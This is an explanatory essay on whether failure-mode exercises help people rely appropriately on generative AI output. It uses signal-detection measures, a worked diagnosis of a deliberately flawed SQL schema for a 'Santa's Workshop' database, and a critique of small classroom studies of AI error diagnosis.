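# Teaching people to diagnose AI errors, and whether it leads them to trust generative models appropriately

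## What appropriate trust in a generative model means and how it is measured

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a request. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write essays, summaries, computer code and structured data such as tables and database designs. They are generative models, which produce new content instead of picking a label from a fixed list. Their output is often right, and it is nearly always fluent even when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that invented material comes in the same confident language as fact, and gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301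 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Some teachers use AI errors in an exercise called failure-mode analysis. A failure mode is a characteristic way in which a system goes wrong, rather than a single mistake; for example, a system may tend to cite plausible papers that don't exist. Learners receive flawed AI output, such as a database design whose links point nowhere, and work out what is wrong, why it went wrong and how to fix it. The hope is that they will then accept AI output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. But they might learn more about databases, or become more wary of AI, without getting better at telling good output from bad. These lessons are hard to judge mostly because people confuse these results with one another.

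### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that the AI will do well. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it. This distinction owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written with autopilots, ships and paper mills in mind. The review describes how beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then actions, though other factors can intervene before the action. For example, an operator may trust a machine but still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or doing so isn't worth the effort.

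People can also rely on a model they don't trust. A student who thinks a chatbot is bad at statistics may still paste in its answer unread when her assignment is due in twenty minutes. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior from interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but consulted them less, for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the study relied on the students' own accounts of their habits rather than records of them. Still, a lesson could convince such a student that the model is unreliable without changing how she uses it.

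Reliance without trust is not always a mistake. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides, perhaps rightly, that following the advice is still the best option.

### Accepting and rejecting

An AI output is right or wrong, and a person accepts it or rejects it, which gives four combinations.

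| | Person accepts | Person rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting output that is right and rejecting or correcting output that is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting right output. These are all actions, so an observer who knows the right answers can count them without asking people how they feel about AI.

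Suppose a learner sees 100 outputs, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Before a lesson, the learner accepts 76 of the right outputs and 14 of the wrong ones. The learner also rejects the other 6 wrong outputs, which makes 82 good decisions in total. Two learners could both start from this point and respond differently to the lesson.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) | d′ |
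|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 76 | 14 | 82 | 1.1 |
| Learner A, afterwards | 60 | 10 | 70 | 0.7 |
| Learner B, afterwards | 74 | 6 | 88 | 2.0 |

Both overrely less than before. A now accepts 10 wrong outputs instead of 14, which would look like a success in a study that reported only that number. But A also rejects 20 right outputs instead of 4, and so makes 70 good decisions, fewer than the 80 anyone could make by accepting everything unread. B catches more of the errors and loses only 2 right outputs in doing so.

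Studies sometimes measure only overreliance or only underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers with experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 13 specifically measured overreliance and 8 specifically measured underreliance, though several used other measures that also capture cases where people ignored good advice.

### Telling right from wrong

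What B has gained and A has not is discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong, as distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, supplies a number for it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, used the theory to analyse how people spot inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The number is the last column of the table, d′ (read "d prime"):

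d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. Before the lesson the learner accepts 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, so d′ is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. For A the shares are 75% and 50%, so d′ is 0.67 − 0, or about 0.7. For B they are 92.5% and 30%, so d′ is 1.44 + 0.52, or about 2.0.

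Each output looks more or less sound to the learner, who accepts those that look sounder than a certain cut-off. Right outputs tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two sets. A more cautious person has a higher cut-off and accepts fewer outputs of both kinds, but d′ stays the same. When d′ is zero, the person accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

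If Learner A had only become more cautious, with d′ staying at 1.1, and had cut acceptance of wrong outputs from 14 to 10, A would still have accepted about 70 of the right ones. A accepted 60, so A became both more cautious and somewhat worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

These values are rough when they come from one person. With only 20 wrong outputs, each d′ in the table has a standard error of between 0.3 and 0.4, so a fall from 1.1 to 0.7 in a single learner could easily be chance, and a real study would need many learners. The formula also gives no finite value for a learner who accepts none of the wrong outputs, because z of zero is minus infinity. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies the usual correction, which is to count half a case instead of none, making the rate 0.5 out of 20, or 2.5%.

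In real studies, people often discriminate poorly between correct and incorrect AI output. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.4, which is not comparable with the table above because the table also counts outputs the learner would have agreed with anyway. Most of the errors came from people keeping their own answer when the AI was right. The AI in these studies gave advice on yes-or-no questions, not essays or code, so it is hard to say how far the results apply to work with a language model. They are at least a reason not to assume that people need to be more suspicious.

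### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. If 80 of 100 outputs are right, a learner who expects 80 to be right is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't know which 20 to reject. Without more information, the learner does best by accepting all 100, which makes 80 of the decisions good.

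Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could recognise, from systematic ones. If all of an AI's errors are random, a person should always follow the AI if it does better on average than they do, and never follow it otherwise. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic. Failure-mode analysis in effect assumes that enough of a language model's errors are systematic for such judgment to be worthwhile.

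For this reason, Lee and See want trust to be more than correct on average. They add resolution, meaning how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, meaning how far it attaches to a particular function at a particular time rather than to the machine as a whole. For a generative model, calibrated trust is best understood as trust that matches the model's reliability on the kind of task at hand. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a university course built on this idea. Students check every reference that a general chatbot supplies from memory, but only a sample of about a quarter of what a research tool extracts directly from a paper. Trust also needs updating, because developers replace their models every few months and a level of trust that was right for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

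### Why measures of the same lesson can disagree

Researchers can test whether a lesson worked by giving people a trust questionnaire, recording how often they accept AI output, or counting how many of their final answers are right, but these methods may give different results.

Questionnaires can measure trust well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, describes a three-item scale whose scores shifted when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and predicted people's intention to rely on it. However, A and B might both finish the lesson with the same lower score. People who trust more also don't necessarily check less well. In one condition of a 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

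People's ratings of their own skill have a similar weakness. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanations of its earlier answers. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. So when Gogovi's students reported much more confidence in detecting invented material after the course, that was only weak evidence that they could detect it. To address this problem, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) combines a trust rating with a task in which participants flag errors. Other researchers test error anticipation, the ability to predict whether the AI will get a given task right.

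The acceptance rate is an improvement because it records behaviour, but it combines the two rows of the table. In the example, it falls from 90% to 70% for A and to 80% for B. B's rate now equals the model's accuracy, but that doesn't guarantee good calibration. A learner could also reach 80% by accepting all 20 wrong outputs and 60 of the right ones, which would be only 60 good decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through a similar case: if an AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, their final accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

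Acceptance also includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without help. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again, and they count only the cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. This two-step design has become standard; Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 papers they examined. It suits a yes-or-no question better than a request to a chatbot, which people often make because they don't yet have an answer of their own.

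Team accuracy, the share of final answers that are right when a person works with an AI, comes closest to what an employer or a patient cares about, but it also depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose learners redo every rejected task themselves. If their own work is right half the time, A goes from 81 right answers before the lesson to 75 after it. If it is right nine times in ten, A goes from 85 to 87. The same loss of discrimination therefore lowers team accuracy for weak students and raises it slightly for strong ones. A lesson that taught only the subject, and raised the accuracy of learners' own work from half to nine in ten, would lift the total from 81 to 85 without changing any decision to accept or reject.

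*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate misjudging how often the AI is right from failing to see which kind of case one is looking at. Learner A would have made more good decisions by accepting more of everything, which suggests underreliance, but A also accepts half of the wrong outputs, which is overreliance according to the table. The framework would compare A with an ideal reasoner who has the same information, and split the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. By that standard, nobody is at fault for accepting an error that the available information could not reveal. However, the researcher must know or estimate what an ideal reasoner would have decided in each case, which is feasible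 for a yes-or-no prediction but much harder for a page of prose.

Trust in generative output is also hard to measure because the output is often partly right. A database design may have nine sound tables and a tenth whose link points nowhere, and a learner who keeps the nine and repairs the tenth has neither accepted nor rejected the design. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording acceptance for each part, or measuring how much of the model's text remains in the person's final version. The two-by-two table still works for the parts if researchers define beforehand what counts as a part.

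## How a failure-mode exercise works: diagnosing a flawed database design

*The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (Hosseini, 2026) describes an undergraduate database design course in which students worked on AI errors. The course had no live classes. Along with lesson plans, short videos, readings, homework and quizzes, students had a three-part AI module each week. First, they practised writing requests to a language model, for example by including a few sample rows when asking for a database query. Next, in the failure-mode analysis, they were shown examples of errors, such as an AI-made diagram with broken links between tables or nonsensical column names, and had to diagnose them. Finally, in a running case study called Santa's Workshop, they had a model propose database designs, looked for errors and revised their requests.

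Hosseini reasons that finding fault with an answer takes analysis and evaluation, which are higher than remembering and applying in Bloom's taxonomy, a well-known ranking of kinds of thinking. Hosseini describes the flawed cases but doesn't print one in full, so the example below is invented, using the Santa's Workshop setting.

### A design for Santa's Workshop

Suppose a student gives a model this brief:

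> Santa keeps a list of children, with each child's name and town. Every gift goes to one child, and one elf makes it. Santa needs each gift's name and its weight in grams, because the sleigh has a load limit. Every elf has a name and works in one workshop.

The student asks for a relational database, which keeps data in tables. Each row of a table stands for one thing, such as one gift, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. The plan of all the tables, columns and links is the schema. The model returns this schema in SQL, the standard language for such databases:

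```sql
CREATE TABLE child (
  child_id     INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  child_name   TEXT,
  town         TEXT
);
CREATE TABLE elf (
  elf_id       INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  elf_name     TEXT
);
CREATE TABLE gift (
  gift_id      INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  gift_name    TEXT,
  data_value_2 INTEGER,
  child_id     INTEGER REFERENCES child (list_number),
  elf_id       INTEGER REFERENCES elf (elf_id),
  elf_workshop TEXT
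);
```

A primary key is a column that identifies each row, so no two gifts share a `gift_id`. A foreign key, created with the keyword `REFERENCES`, is a column whose values must match a key in another table. Because `elf_id` in the gift table refers to `elf_id` in the elf table, the database can reject a gift whose `elf_id` isn't in the elf table. Referential integrity is the guarantee that every such link leads to an existing row.

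The design has three errors. A full diagnosis of each covers the symptom, the rule the design breaks, the likely cause in the model, the repair, and a check that would have caught the error. The check is the part most likely to be useful later, because a student can apply it to a design that nobody has marked as flawed.

### The link to a missing column

The student runs the script in PostgreSQL, a database system. The script creates the first two tables, then stops with an error because the child table has no `list_number` column. A foreign key has to refer to an existing column that identifies a single row. Here that column is `child_id`, so replacing `list_number` with `child_id` repairs the link.

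The model probably produced `list_number` because it is a likely name for a column about children on Santa's list. It does not check each name against the actual tables as it generates text. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes the same pattern in database queries, where models make up plausible column names and links that match nothing in the database. In experiments in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), 97.6% of the queries from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, failed this way when the model had no access to the schema.

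That model had no access to the correct names. In Santa's Workshop the child table is only a few lines above the mistake, so the error should be much rarer, though it can still happen. *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling* (Félix, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) shows a sample in which a link from appointments to doctors referred to a column that did not exist. When a second prompt told the model to check the design, it found and corrected the error.

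A student cannot see inside the model, so any explanation of an error is a hypothesis. The student can test it by changing the request and seeing whether the error goes away. In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a large scale. They had GPT-5.4-mini describe existing databases and a second model rebuild them from the descriptions. On 239 designs from software projects, the rebuilt foreign keys scored 0.228 out of 1 when the descriptions were short summaries, and 0.909 when the researchers had asked for complete ones. This suggests that many bad or missing links probably come from requests that don't state them. The score counts only exact matches with the original design, so some "wrong" links may have been reasonable alternatives.

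Running the script catches this error in PostgreSQL but not in every system. SQLite, a small database that many apps contain, leaves foreign-key checking off by default and can create the faulty table without reporting an error. Even with checking on, SQLite detects some faults of this kind only when someone changes the data, as its own test code shows.

A safer test is to turn checking on and then try to add two gifts, one for a child in the table and one for a child who is not. The database should accept the first and reject the second. With the faulty link, SQLite would reject both. The PostgreSQL tutorial includes a similar test, in which the database rejects a weather record for Berkeley because Berkeley is not in the table of cities.

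### The column with no meaning

Once the student has repaired the link, the script runs, and a student who takes a successful run as proof that the design is sound might stop there. The database accepts `data_value_2` because a column can have almost any name. But one elf might enter a gift's weight and another its price, and nothing in the table would show which number is which. The name breaks no formal rule, but by convention a column's name should describe what it holds, preferably with the unit.

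The student can find the repair by checking each requirement in the brief for a matching column. Weight is the only fact about a gift without an obvious column, so `data_value_2` presumably holds it and should be renamed `weight_grams`. If the table already held data, the student would first have to ask whoever entered the numbers what they mean, since a wrong guess would label prices as weights.

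The reason a model would do this is less clear. Names like `data_value_2` are common in sample code and exported spreadsheets, and a model may fall back on one when the request doesn't name a quantity. But this brief does name the quantity, and recent models seem to make this mistake rarely. Félix and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3 design a database of people entering a hospital, using three briefs of increasing difficulty, and marked the results against a 26-point checklist. With the prompting method that included a self-check, GPT-5.1 met 93% of the clarity points, which include meaningful column names, but only 33% of the completeness points. Qwen-3 met all of the clarity points and none of the completeness points.

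Each of these percentages comes from only three designs, but they suggest that a student is more likely to see a tidy design that leaves something out than one with silly names. If the model had left out the weight altogether, there would have been no odd name to notice, and a student could have found the gap only by comparing the design with the brief. An exercise that uses only visibly strange output gives no practice at finding omissions.

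### The fact in the wrong table

The `elf_workshop` column causes a problem once the table has some rows. It still looks sensible, because the script runs, the name is clear, and anyone looking at a gift can see where its maker works.

| gift_id | gift_name | elf_id | elf_workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | wooden train | 7 | North Hall |
| 102 | kite | 7 | North Hall |
| 103 | drum | 9 | Paint Shop |

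Elf 7 has made two gifts, so the table stores elf 7's workshop twice. If elf 7 moves to the Paint Shop and someone updates only the first row, the table lists elf 7 in two workshops. An elf who has not yet made a gift has no recorded workshop. Deleting the drum's row also deletes the only record of where elf 9 works.

Designers avoid such problems through normalisation, which means arranging columns so that the database holds each fact only once. It has a series of increasingly strict standards called normal forms, and this table breaks the third. The definition uses dependencies. B depends on A, written A → B, when each value of A goes with exactly one value of B. A may be one column or several together. A table that meets the earlier standards is in third normal form if, for every dependency A → B where B is not already part of A, either A is enough to identify a row or B is part of some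 key. The gift table contains this chain:

gift_id → elf_id → elf_workshop

The first arrow is allowed, because `gift_id` identifies a row. The second is not. One elf makes many gifts, so `elf_id` does not identify a row of the gift table, and `elf_workshop` is not part of any key. The workshop is really a fact about the elf, and it belongs to the gift only by way of the elf, which makes it a transitive dependency. The repair is to move the column to the elf table. With all three repairs, the last two tables become:

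```sql
CREATE TABLE elf (
  elf_id       INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  elf_name     TEXT,
  workshop     TEXT
);
CREATE TABLE gift (
  gift_id      INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  gift_name    TEXT,
  weight_grams INTEGER,
  child_id     INTEGER REFERENCES child (child_id),
  elf_id       INTEGER REFERENCES elf (elf_id)
);
```

The likely cause is that the brief only implies the dependency, in the words "works in one workshop", and models are poor at inferring dependencies. *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could repair designs that broke various normal forms. The models averaged 0.338 out of 1 when given the dependencies and 0.205 when they had to infer them from sample rows and written business rules. All four are fairly old models that anyone can download.

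A newer model, GPT-5.1, made a closely related error when Félix and colleagues used it. It linked each visit to both a hospital and a department, although the department already determines the hospital, so the database could record a visit to hospital A in a department of hospital B.

Any database system will accept `elf_workshop` without an error. The student could query for elves with two different workshops, but the query would find nothing until the data was already wrong. The student can catch the flaw beforehand by asking what each column depends on and writing down the dependencies as arrows.

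Whether the workshop column is in the right place depends on the brief, so no one can find the error from the SQL alone. If elves moved between workshops and Santa wanted to know where each gift was made, the workshop would be a fact about the gift, and the column would belong where the model put it. This error is therefore much harder to find than the broken link, and practice on broken links may not help anyone find it.

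### What the course measured

Thirteen students took Hosseini's course. At the start they took an ungraded test of seven multiple-choice questions about databases. The midterm and final exams repeated these questions, some with small changes. The mean score rose from 4.25 to 6.83 out of 7, and the average gain was about one and a half times the standard deviation of the gains (Cohen's d = 1.49). This is a large improvement and is unlikely to be due to chance.

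The scores probably come from 12 students rather than 13, because the mean for every question is a multiple of one twelfth, such as 0.583 or 0.917. On the later test, these means add up to 6.75 instead of 6.83, a difference of one correct answer, which changes little.

A much bigger problem is that these students had just taken a whole database course, in which they watched videos, did readings and homework, and practised writing requests. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of diagnosing AI errors from the effect of everything else. The students had also seen the questions before, and had more reason to try hard in an exam than in an ungraded test. Hosseini acknowledges the small class and the lack of a control group, and presents the study mainly as a test of whether such a course is feasible.

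Hosseini nevertheless concludes that work of this kind can improve "metacognitive calibration", meaning how well people judge their own knowledge. The evidence is a survey at the start of the course, in which students rated their own AI literacy and answered five factual questions about AI. The two scores correlated at −0.39 (p ≈ .21), so students who rated themselves higher tended to answer somewhat fewer questions correctly. Hosseini suggests that students may overestimate their abilities.

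But with 12 students, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.79 to 0.24, which includes zero. Even a clearly negative correlation would not show overestimation, since it could also arise if every student underestimated themselves and the best-informed did so most. Students took the survey only once, before the teaching, so it cannot show that anything improved.

Hosseini also found almost no correlation between students' gains and their self-rated AI literacy (r = 0.05), and inferred that the course benefited everyone whatever their initial confidence. However, nearly everyone finished with 6 or 7 out of 7, so a student's gain mostly reflects how low they started. A sample of 12 is also far too small to rule out a substantial correlation.

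None of these measures concerns trust or reliance. The five AI questions cover the meaning of tokens, prompts, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning, and how to get output in a strict format. A student could answer all five correctly and still accept `elf_workshop`. Hosseini did not ask students how often they expected the model to be right, or record which of its designs they accepted. Students revised AI designs and justified their changes as part of the course, but Hosseini does not report how many errors they caught or how many sound parts they changed needlessly.

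The gain in database knowledge may well have helped students find flaws, because nobody can find a transitive dependency without knowing what one is. But it is no evidence that their trust in AI became better calibrated, since the same gain could have occurred in a class that had come to distrust every AI design, or in one that kept pasting them in without reading them.

### Mixing sound designs with flawed ones

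A teacher has to show students both good and bad designs to find out whether they can tell them apart. If every design in an exercise is flawed, a student who rejects everything gets full marks. The teacher also can't calculate d′ without some correct outputs. Hosseini's students probably saw some sound output in the Santa's Workshop case study, where they worked with whatever the model gave them, but the failure-mode cases were meant to show what can go wrong.

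*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026), a review of teaching with AI, recommends repeatedly showing students a deliberate mix of output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but unsuited to the context, or correct for the wrong reason. Constructed cases from Santa's Workshop could cover all of these.

| Kind of output | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
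| Correct | The repaired design above | Accept it |
| Obviously wrong | A foreign key to `child (list_number)` | Repair the link |
| Subtly wrong | The elf's workshop in the gift table | Move the column |
| Plausible but unsuited to the context | One workshop column in the elf table, when the brief has elves splitting their week between two workshops | Add a table that links elves to workshops |
| Correct for the wrong reason | The workshop in the elf table, with the explanation that this always makes queries faster | Keep the design and reject the explanation |

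Mahmoud argues that fluent output can be most persuasive to the learners who know least about the subject, and that students also need independent ways to check whether output is right, such as tests, specifications and documentation. Mahmoud draws on studies of how students with more or less prior knowledge use AI, not on a trial comparing mixed exercises with exercises on flawed output alone. The recommendation is reasonable but still needs testing.

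Including sound designs in the exercise would also discourage students from "repairing" things that already work. Models make this mistake too. When Koh and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B fully normalised designs, it split 57% of them into more tables. A student who asks a model to check a sound design may therefore get back a worse one.

Some teachers use real AI answers, which usually mix correct and incorrect claims. In *Spot the Error*, a University of Toronto lesson plan by Safieh Moghaddam for a linguistics class of 50, students get an unedited AI answer and spend three to five minutes individually marking passages they doubt. In groups of two or three, they then decide whether each passage is wrong, unclear or acceptable, and pick the three to five most important errors. The discussion gives them some practice at withdrawing false alarms. But Moghaddam deliberately chooses an imperfect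 answer, so students can be sure there is something to find.

The strongest models of late 2026 would probably produce a sound design from a brief as short as Santa's, though none of the database studies described here tested them. To give students errors to diagnose, teachers may have to save old ones, plant new ones (a method called bug injection) or set harder tasks.

In *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era*, Islam and Roelleke (2026) chose harder tasks for a database course with about 270 students. They and their colleagues tested draft questions on tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, and rewrote those the tools answered too easily. Students then had to submit an AI answer, write their own version, explain the differences and rate the AI's work. Students who thought the AI answer needed no changes could still get full marks if they explained why it was good enough.

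In a practice exam, 25 students made 50 attempts at such questions and completed all the parts in 22 of them. In 20 of those 22 attempts, students criticised or corrected the AI answer on a technical point. In 5 of the 22, they judged it broadly sufficient, and in some they did both. Islam and Roelleke do not report how many of these judgments were right.

They do describe one subtle error. The AI had put a data source, its owner and its provider in one table, where the course called for separate, linked tables. The answer looked plausible, much as `elf_workshop` does, and only a small number of students noticed and corrected the error. In the assessed coursework, students averaged 11.5 marks out of 18 on the questions about SQL queries, but only 6.6 on those about database design.

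## Why diagnosing errors might change reliance, and why it might not

Teachers who use failure-mode analysis hope to change what students do weeks later, with output that nobody has marked as flawed. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. The model's errors fall into patterns common enough to learn.
2. Diagnosing examples teaches learners those patterns.
3. Learners recognise the patterns in new output without anyone telling them to look.
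4. Learners can then check the output or do the task themselves.
5. Learners don't start rejecting good output.

The benefit shrinks at each step. The learner in the earlier example accepts 14 of 20 wrong outputs. Suppose 10 of those 14 errors follow some pattern, the lesson covers the patterns behind 5 of them, and the learner notices 4 of those 5 and can confirm 3. The learner now accepts 11 wrong outputs instead of 14. Although every step went fairly well, the lesson removed only about a fifth of the overreliance.

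### How seeing errors changes trust

According to Lee and See, people form trust in a machine from information about its performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Failure-mode analysis gives students information about performance and process. For example, a student who sees that a link points to a missing column learns that the model writes likely names without checking them against the tables.

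People can take in information about a machine by reasoning about it, by putting the machine in a familiar category, or through feelings such as unease when it fails. Lee and See call these routes analytic, analogical and affective, and argue that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. So the same exercise could change trust in different ways. One student might reason that the model is weak at dependencies that a brief only implies, another might class it with unreliable websites, and a third might just come away uneasy. Only the first student's conclusion helps in deciding which outputs to check.

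In Lee and See's terms, the lesson should improve the resolution and specificity of trust. Students would trust some kinds of output less, and others as much as before or more. Their average trust might not change, in which case a questionnaire with a single trust score would not detect the improvement.

Trust can be this specific. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those controllers were separate, whereas a chatbot designs tables, writes queries and explains both in the same window and the same tone. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that general-purpose models can foster an illusion of universal competence. A few bad errors could just as easily give users the impression that a model is bad at everything, because nothing on the screen separates one ability from another.

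### Errors that follow a pattern

Error patterns are useful because they help a student decide which outputs to check. Suppose that 60 of the 100 outputs in the example are tables of facts that the brief states outright, and the model gets 57 of them right. The other 40 depend on facts that the brief only implies, and the model gets 23 right and 17 wrong. A student who knows this and checks perfectly can find 17 of the 20 errors by checking only those 40 outputs. If errors were equally common in both groups, checking 40 outputs would find only 8 errors on average.

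The database studies described earlier suggest that such differences exist, since models inferred dependencies poorly and some tidy designs left out requirements. In academic research, Gogovi reports that general chatbots writing citations from memory get specific details wrong in 30–50% of cases, while tools that extract facts from the paper itself make far fewer errors. The 30–50% figure comes from earlier studies, and Gogovi did not test it on the tools in the course.

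Error patterns go out of date as models change. A student who learned from an old model that chatbots invent column names may now spend time looking for a rare error and overlook a missing requirement. Teachers could choose broader patterns that should last longer, such as "the model fills gaps in a brief with guesses". But a broad pattern also fits a lot of correct output, so it narrows the search less. The broadest warning, that AI can be wrong, will always be true but doesn't help anyone choose what to check. The patterns worth teaching are specific enough to guide checking and broad enough to last, and researchers have to measure which patterns those are for a given model.

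### Learning from wrong examples

Long before chatbots, education researchers studied erroneous worked examples, which are step-by-step solutions that contain a mistake. The idea is that explaining why a step is wrong weakens the learner's own misconceptions and draws attention to the principle behind the right step. Barbieri and Silla (2023) link the benefit of these examples in algebra to fewer misconceptions and to explanations based on principles.

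Studying erroneous examples improves learning slightly on average. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving. The mean effect on learning was 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 55th percentile. The effect was larger when learners received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves.

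Stark, Kopp and Fischer found something similar with 153 medical students, who gained the most diagnostic knowledge from erroneous examples combined with detailed feedback. Failure-mode analysis includes explaining the errors, so it is probably one of the more effective versions, provided that someone tells students whether their diagnoses are right.

The study closest to Santa's Workshop is *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?* (Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews, 2016). Students in a university database course alternated between solving SQL problems and studying examples. One group studied ten correct examples, while the other studied five correct ones and five with errors to find and fix.

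Novices in the group with erroneous examples improved from 39% to 88% on questions that asked them to repair faulty queries, while novices in the other group improved from 42% to 57%. But each group had only six novices, and 38 of the 64 students who began the study never finished the final test. The two groups' total scores did not differ significantly. Students also knew that the queries in the repair questions were wrong, so their improvement doesn't show whether they could tell faulty queries from sound ones.

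Theory suggests that sound examples would help learners identify which features are related to a flaw. In a contrasting case, the learner compares two examples that differ in one important feature, such as two gift databases that are identical except for which table holds the elf's workshop. A student who sees only the flawed database can't be sure which features are related to the flaw, and might come to suspect every table with many columns. Chen and colleagues report that Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) taught decimals with both correct and incorrect examples, and that learners gained more knowledge than with correct examples alone.

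The benefit of studying errors may depend on prior knowledge. Chen and colleagues also describe work by Große and Renkl (2007) on probability, in which erroneous examples helped advanced students apply what they had learned to very different problems, while novices did better when the errors were highlighted. Finding errors is hard for beginners because they have to work out the correct solution while searching for the wrong step. UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a university teaching guide that summarises a 2025 review, suggests that teachers add more error analysis as students gain expertise. However, Stark and colleagues found that the benefit did not depend on prior knowledge, so detailed feedback may make up for some of the knowledge novices lack.

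A more fundamental reason to doubt that these results carry over to AI is that traditional erroneous examples usually contain mistakes that learners make themselves, such as adding the denominators of two fractions. Studying such an example corrects the learner. Few students would invent a `list_number` column that isn't in their own table, so diagnosing that error corrects no misconception about databases. It may still teach them something about the model, but research on erroneous examples hasn't tested that. Students probably do make mistakes like `elf_workshop`, so the older research applies more directly to that example, but they mostly learn about normalisation from it rather than about the model.

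### Noticing errors without a prompt

During the exercise, students know there is an error to find. In ordinary use they are trying to finish an assignment, and checking competes with other things for their attention. Lee and See describe a similar contrast in aviation research. People whose only task was to watch the automation detected almost all of its failures, but people who also had other tasks missed many, and experienced pilots showed the same weakness. A student could therefore do very well in a failure-mode exercise and still miss the same error while working on an assignment.

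When failures are rare and checking takes effort, the harm from an occasional missed error may not justify constant checking, so missing some errors isn't always careless. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that people with limited time and attention may accept output without checking it when a task demands more than they can process.

Knowing the patterns should help here because students can check for specific errors, which takes less work. Writing out the dependencies of one suspicious table, for example, takes much less work than rereading the whole design. Checking may also become a habit, so that a student who sees a foreign key automatically looks for the column it refers to. A fair test of whether this happens after a single course would have to use tasks in which nobody mentions errors.

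### Being able to check

Someone who cannot design a database often cannot see that a design is bad. A student may remember that models misplace facts and still not know whether `elf_workshop` is misplaced, because that depends on what the brief implies about elves. Gogovi makes the same point about research, where invented material often fits the field and is internally consistent, so spotting it takes deep knowledge of the discipline.

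Mahmoud cites Prather and colleagues, who observed that stronger students among novice programmers could ignore poor AI suggestions, while struggling students could end up further off course. If subject knowledge has this effect, a lesson on AI errors might help stronger students the most, although struggling students need it more.

Without the ability to check, knowing a pattern can even make decisions worse. Consider a student who knows that the model is weak on the 40 outputs with implied facts, but can't tell the good ones from the bad. If the student rejects all 40 and accepts the other 60, that makes 17 + 57 = 74 good decisions, fewer than the 80 from accepting everything. More generally, let p be the chance that an output of a certain kind is wrong. Accepting it has an expected cost of p × (cost of accepting a wrong output), and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost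 of rejecting a right output). Rejecting is better when

p > cost of rejecting a right output / (cost of rejecting a right output + cost of accepting a wrong one)
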